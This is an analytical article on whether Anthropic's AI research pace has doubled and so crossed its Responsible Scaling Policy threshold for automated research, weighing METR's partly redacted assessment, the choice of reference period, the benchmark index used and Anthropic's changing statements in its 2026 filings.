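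A one-time jump and a faster pace can look the same over a year but lead to different forecasts. Suppose a company that used to gain 14 points a year gains 28 in one year. If its pace has doubled, it should gain another 28 the next year. If it made a one-time jump of 14 points on top of its usual gain, it should gain only 14.

Anthropic may have had both a sudden jump and a faster pace afterwards. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had an AI model redraw METR's graph with other trend lines. A jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Starting the faster pace ten weeks later gave a pace 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's pace has now roughly doubled but was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

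METR had evidence beyond the index, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it said this information could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models.

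Accepting the doubling therefore depends partly on trusting METR. METR disclosed the redactions, and also that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, which are both reasons to trust it. But it also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic can meet it in either of two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which requires that:

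- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the reference rate
- automation of research or engineering could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, computing power or general productivity
- a continuation of the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration

Progress has to be double each of two reference rates. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research. The other is the fastest rate it has observed without such contributions over at least three generations of models.

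Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as a ninefold increase in computing power. A year at double the pace would have the effect of an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

The policy used a different reference in February 2026, when it described the threshold as compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that it reworded the threshold in April because readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity.

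### Which earlier period?

The threshold is harder to reach when the reference is the fastest sustained rate instead of an average. At one hypothetical company, the best model now gains 28 points a year.

| Reference period | Points a year | Current pace ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|
| Several early years | 7 | 4.0 |
| The two years before the speedup | 14 | 2.0 |
| The fastest three generations in those two years | 20 | 1.4 |

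Depending on the row, the company has far exceeded a threshold of 2, only just reached it or fallen well short of it, although its current pace is the same in all of them.

Measurement error may also make the fastest stretch look faster than it was. Epoch AI estimates Gemini 3 Pro's score at 154 points, with an uncertainty interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the first model in a one-year stretch scores 3 points too low and the last one 3 points too high, a true gain of 14 points looks like 20. Anyone who searches the record for the fastest stretch will tend to pick one with errors like these, which raises the reference rate.

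In the real record, the pace has changed at least twice. Epoch AI found that the best score from any company grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. Around that time, companies began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A comparison with a reference period that ends before April 2024 would therefore include this earlier speedup in the acceleration, even though AI agents were then too weak to do much research.

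The blogger nostalgebraist used the same history to question METR's result in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread. The 2024 speedup was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed nothing similar until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, so the frontier is not moving at four times its original pace. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's speedup shouldn't be the same one OpenAI had, caused by large-scale training of reasoning models and arriving about a year later.

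If this is right, METR's reference period was unusually slow for a leading company, because Anthropic had not yet caught up with a method that OpenAI was already using. The figure of 1.4 with all developers included is consistent with this explanation. The two other explanations METR offers are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

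The policy wording is unclear about whether OpenAI's pace counts. The fastest rate Anthropic has "observed" could include progress at other companies, since anyone can test their models. If so, 1.4 is closer to the relevant figure, and Anthropic was well short of a doubling. If only Anthropic's own models count, 1.9 is closer, and its interval includes values above and below 2.

### Which index?

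All these ratios assume that a point gained in 2026 represents as much progress as a point gained in 2024. Suppose the invented company's models scored 100, 114 and 142 in successive years, so the second gain was twice the first. On an index built from other benchmarks, the same models might score 100, 114 and 134. The order would be the same, but the second gain would be only 1.4 times the first.

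Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's use different benchmarks. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's includes more coding and more tasks for agents, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch AI's. Todd thinks Anthropic's is the better one to watch, because coding agents matter more for speeding up AI research. That is a good reason to prefer it for this purpose, but the emphasis on coding also means that a company can raise its measured pace by concentrating on coding.

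Even on a single scale, equal gains are not necessarily equally hard to make, as Nguyen and Fithian found for METR's time horizons. dprkay suspects that index scores may tend to form straight lines however the models are progressing, because people design benchmarks in response to models and train models in response to benchmarks. METR says that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

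However, the acceleration is probably not just an artefact of Anthropic's index, since nostalgebraist also sees the late-2025 change in the ordinary ECI. It is less clear how large the acceleration is, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

### Computing power, staff and AI

Growth in computing power contributes to progress every year, but it can explain an acceleration only if that growth has sped up. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. A company could still have changed how it divides its computing power. dprkay thinks reasoning training now takes such a large share that doubling it again may be impossible.

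The same reasoning applies to staff. dprkay guesses that the number of researchers working on capabilities grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. If it grew equally fast before October 2025, hiring was already contributing to the old pace, so it doesn't explain the change. But of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another named it as one of the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation that didn't involve AI, but Anthropic redacted that explanation.

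Progress can also become easier for a while. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes part of the recent speedup to new training methods that yielded more progress for the same effort.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. This could reconcile its view with nostalgebraist's, because reasoning training might have started the speedup and AI assistance might have kept it going. Anthropic redacted the evidence that would show this.

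If the invented company's pace rose from 14 to 28 points a year and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI added about 11 points and other causes added 3. Without AI, the company would now gain about 17 points a year, so its current pace is double its old one but only about 1.7 times what it would be today without AI. On a strict reading, Anthropic's policy requires a doubling by both comparisons, which raises the threshold from 28 to about 34 points a year. This calculation assumes that the effects of the different causes add together, which may be wrong if AI makes extra staff or computing power more useful.

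Measures of researchers' output don't resolve the question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In May, METR (2026) judged that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report also provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people answer such questions unreliably.

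### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's assessment that the threshold "has already been crossed". Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The conclusion assumes that the pace in METR's reference period fairly represents the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and nostalgebraist's argument puts that assumption in doubt.

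Cotra also argues that doubling overall progress requires making researchers much more than twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows threefold in a year, an 81-fold increase requires algorithms to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, a simple economic model gives

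rate of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

Without more computing power for experiments, making progress two to three times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

Anthropic staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to her own figure. The agreement only weakly supports her figure, because she assumes from the start that AI has doubled the pace and because staff estimates can be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

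Anthropic's position changed within a few months. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the change through the company's reports and the documents it filed to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | AI speeds up progress by a factor of less than 2 |
| November 2 | Amended share prospectus | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
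| November 9 | Safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the prospectus | Anthropic has met it |

The unredacted report was less certain than the August statement. It put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators, but the uncertainty was too large to distinguish that from 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

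Anthropic made its November determination "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The policy reasonably permits this, because benchmark scores show faster research only after the resulting models exist, and Anthropic admits that it has previously recognized an acceleration only afterwards. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a past trend. Zinner notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them or when.
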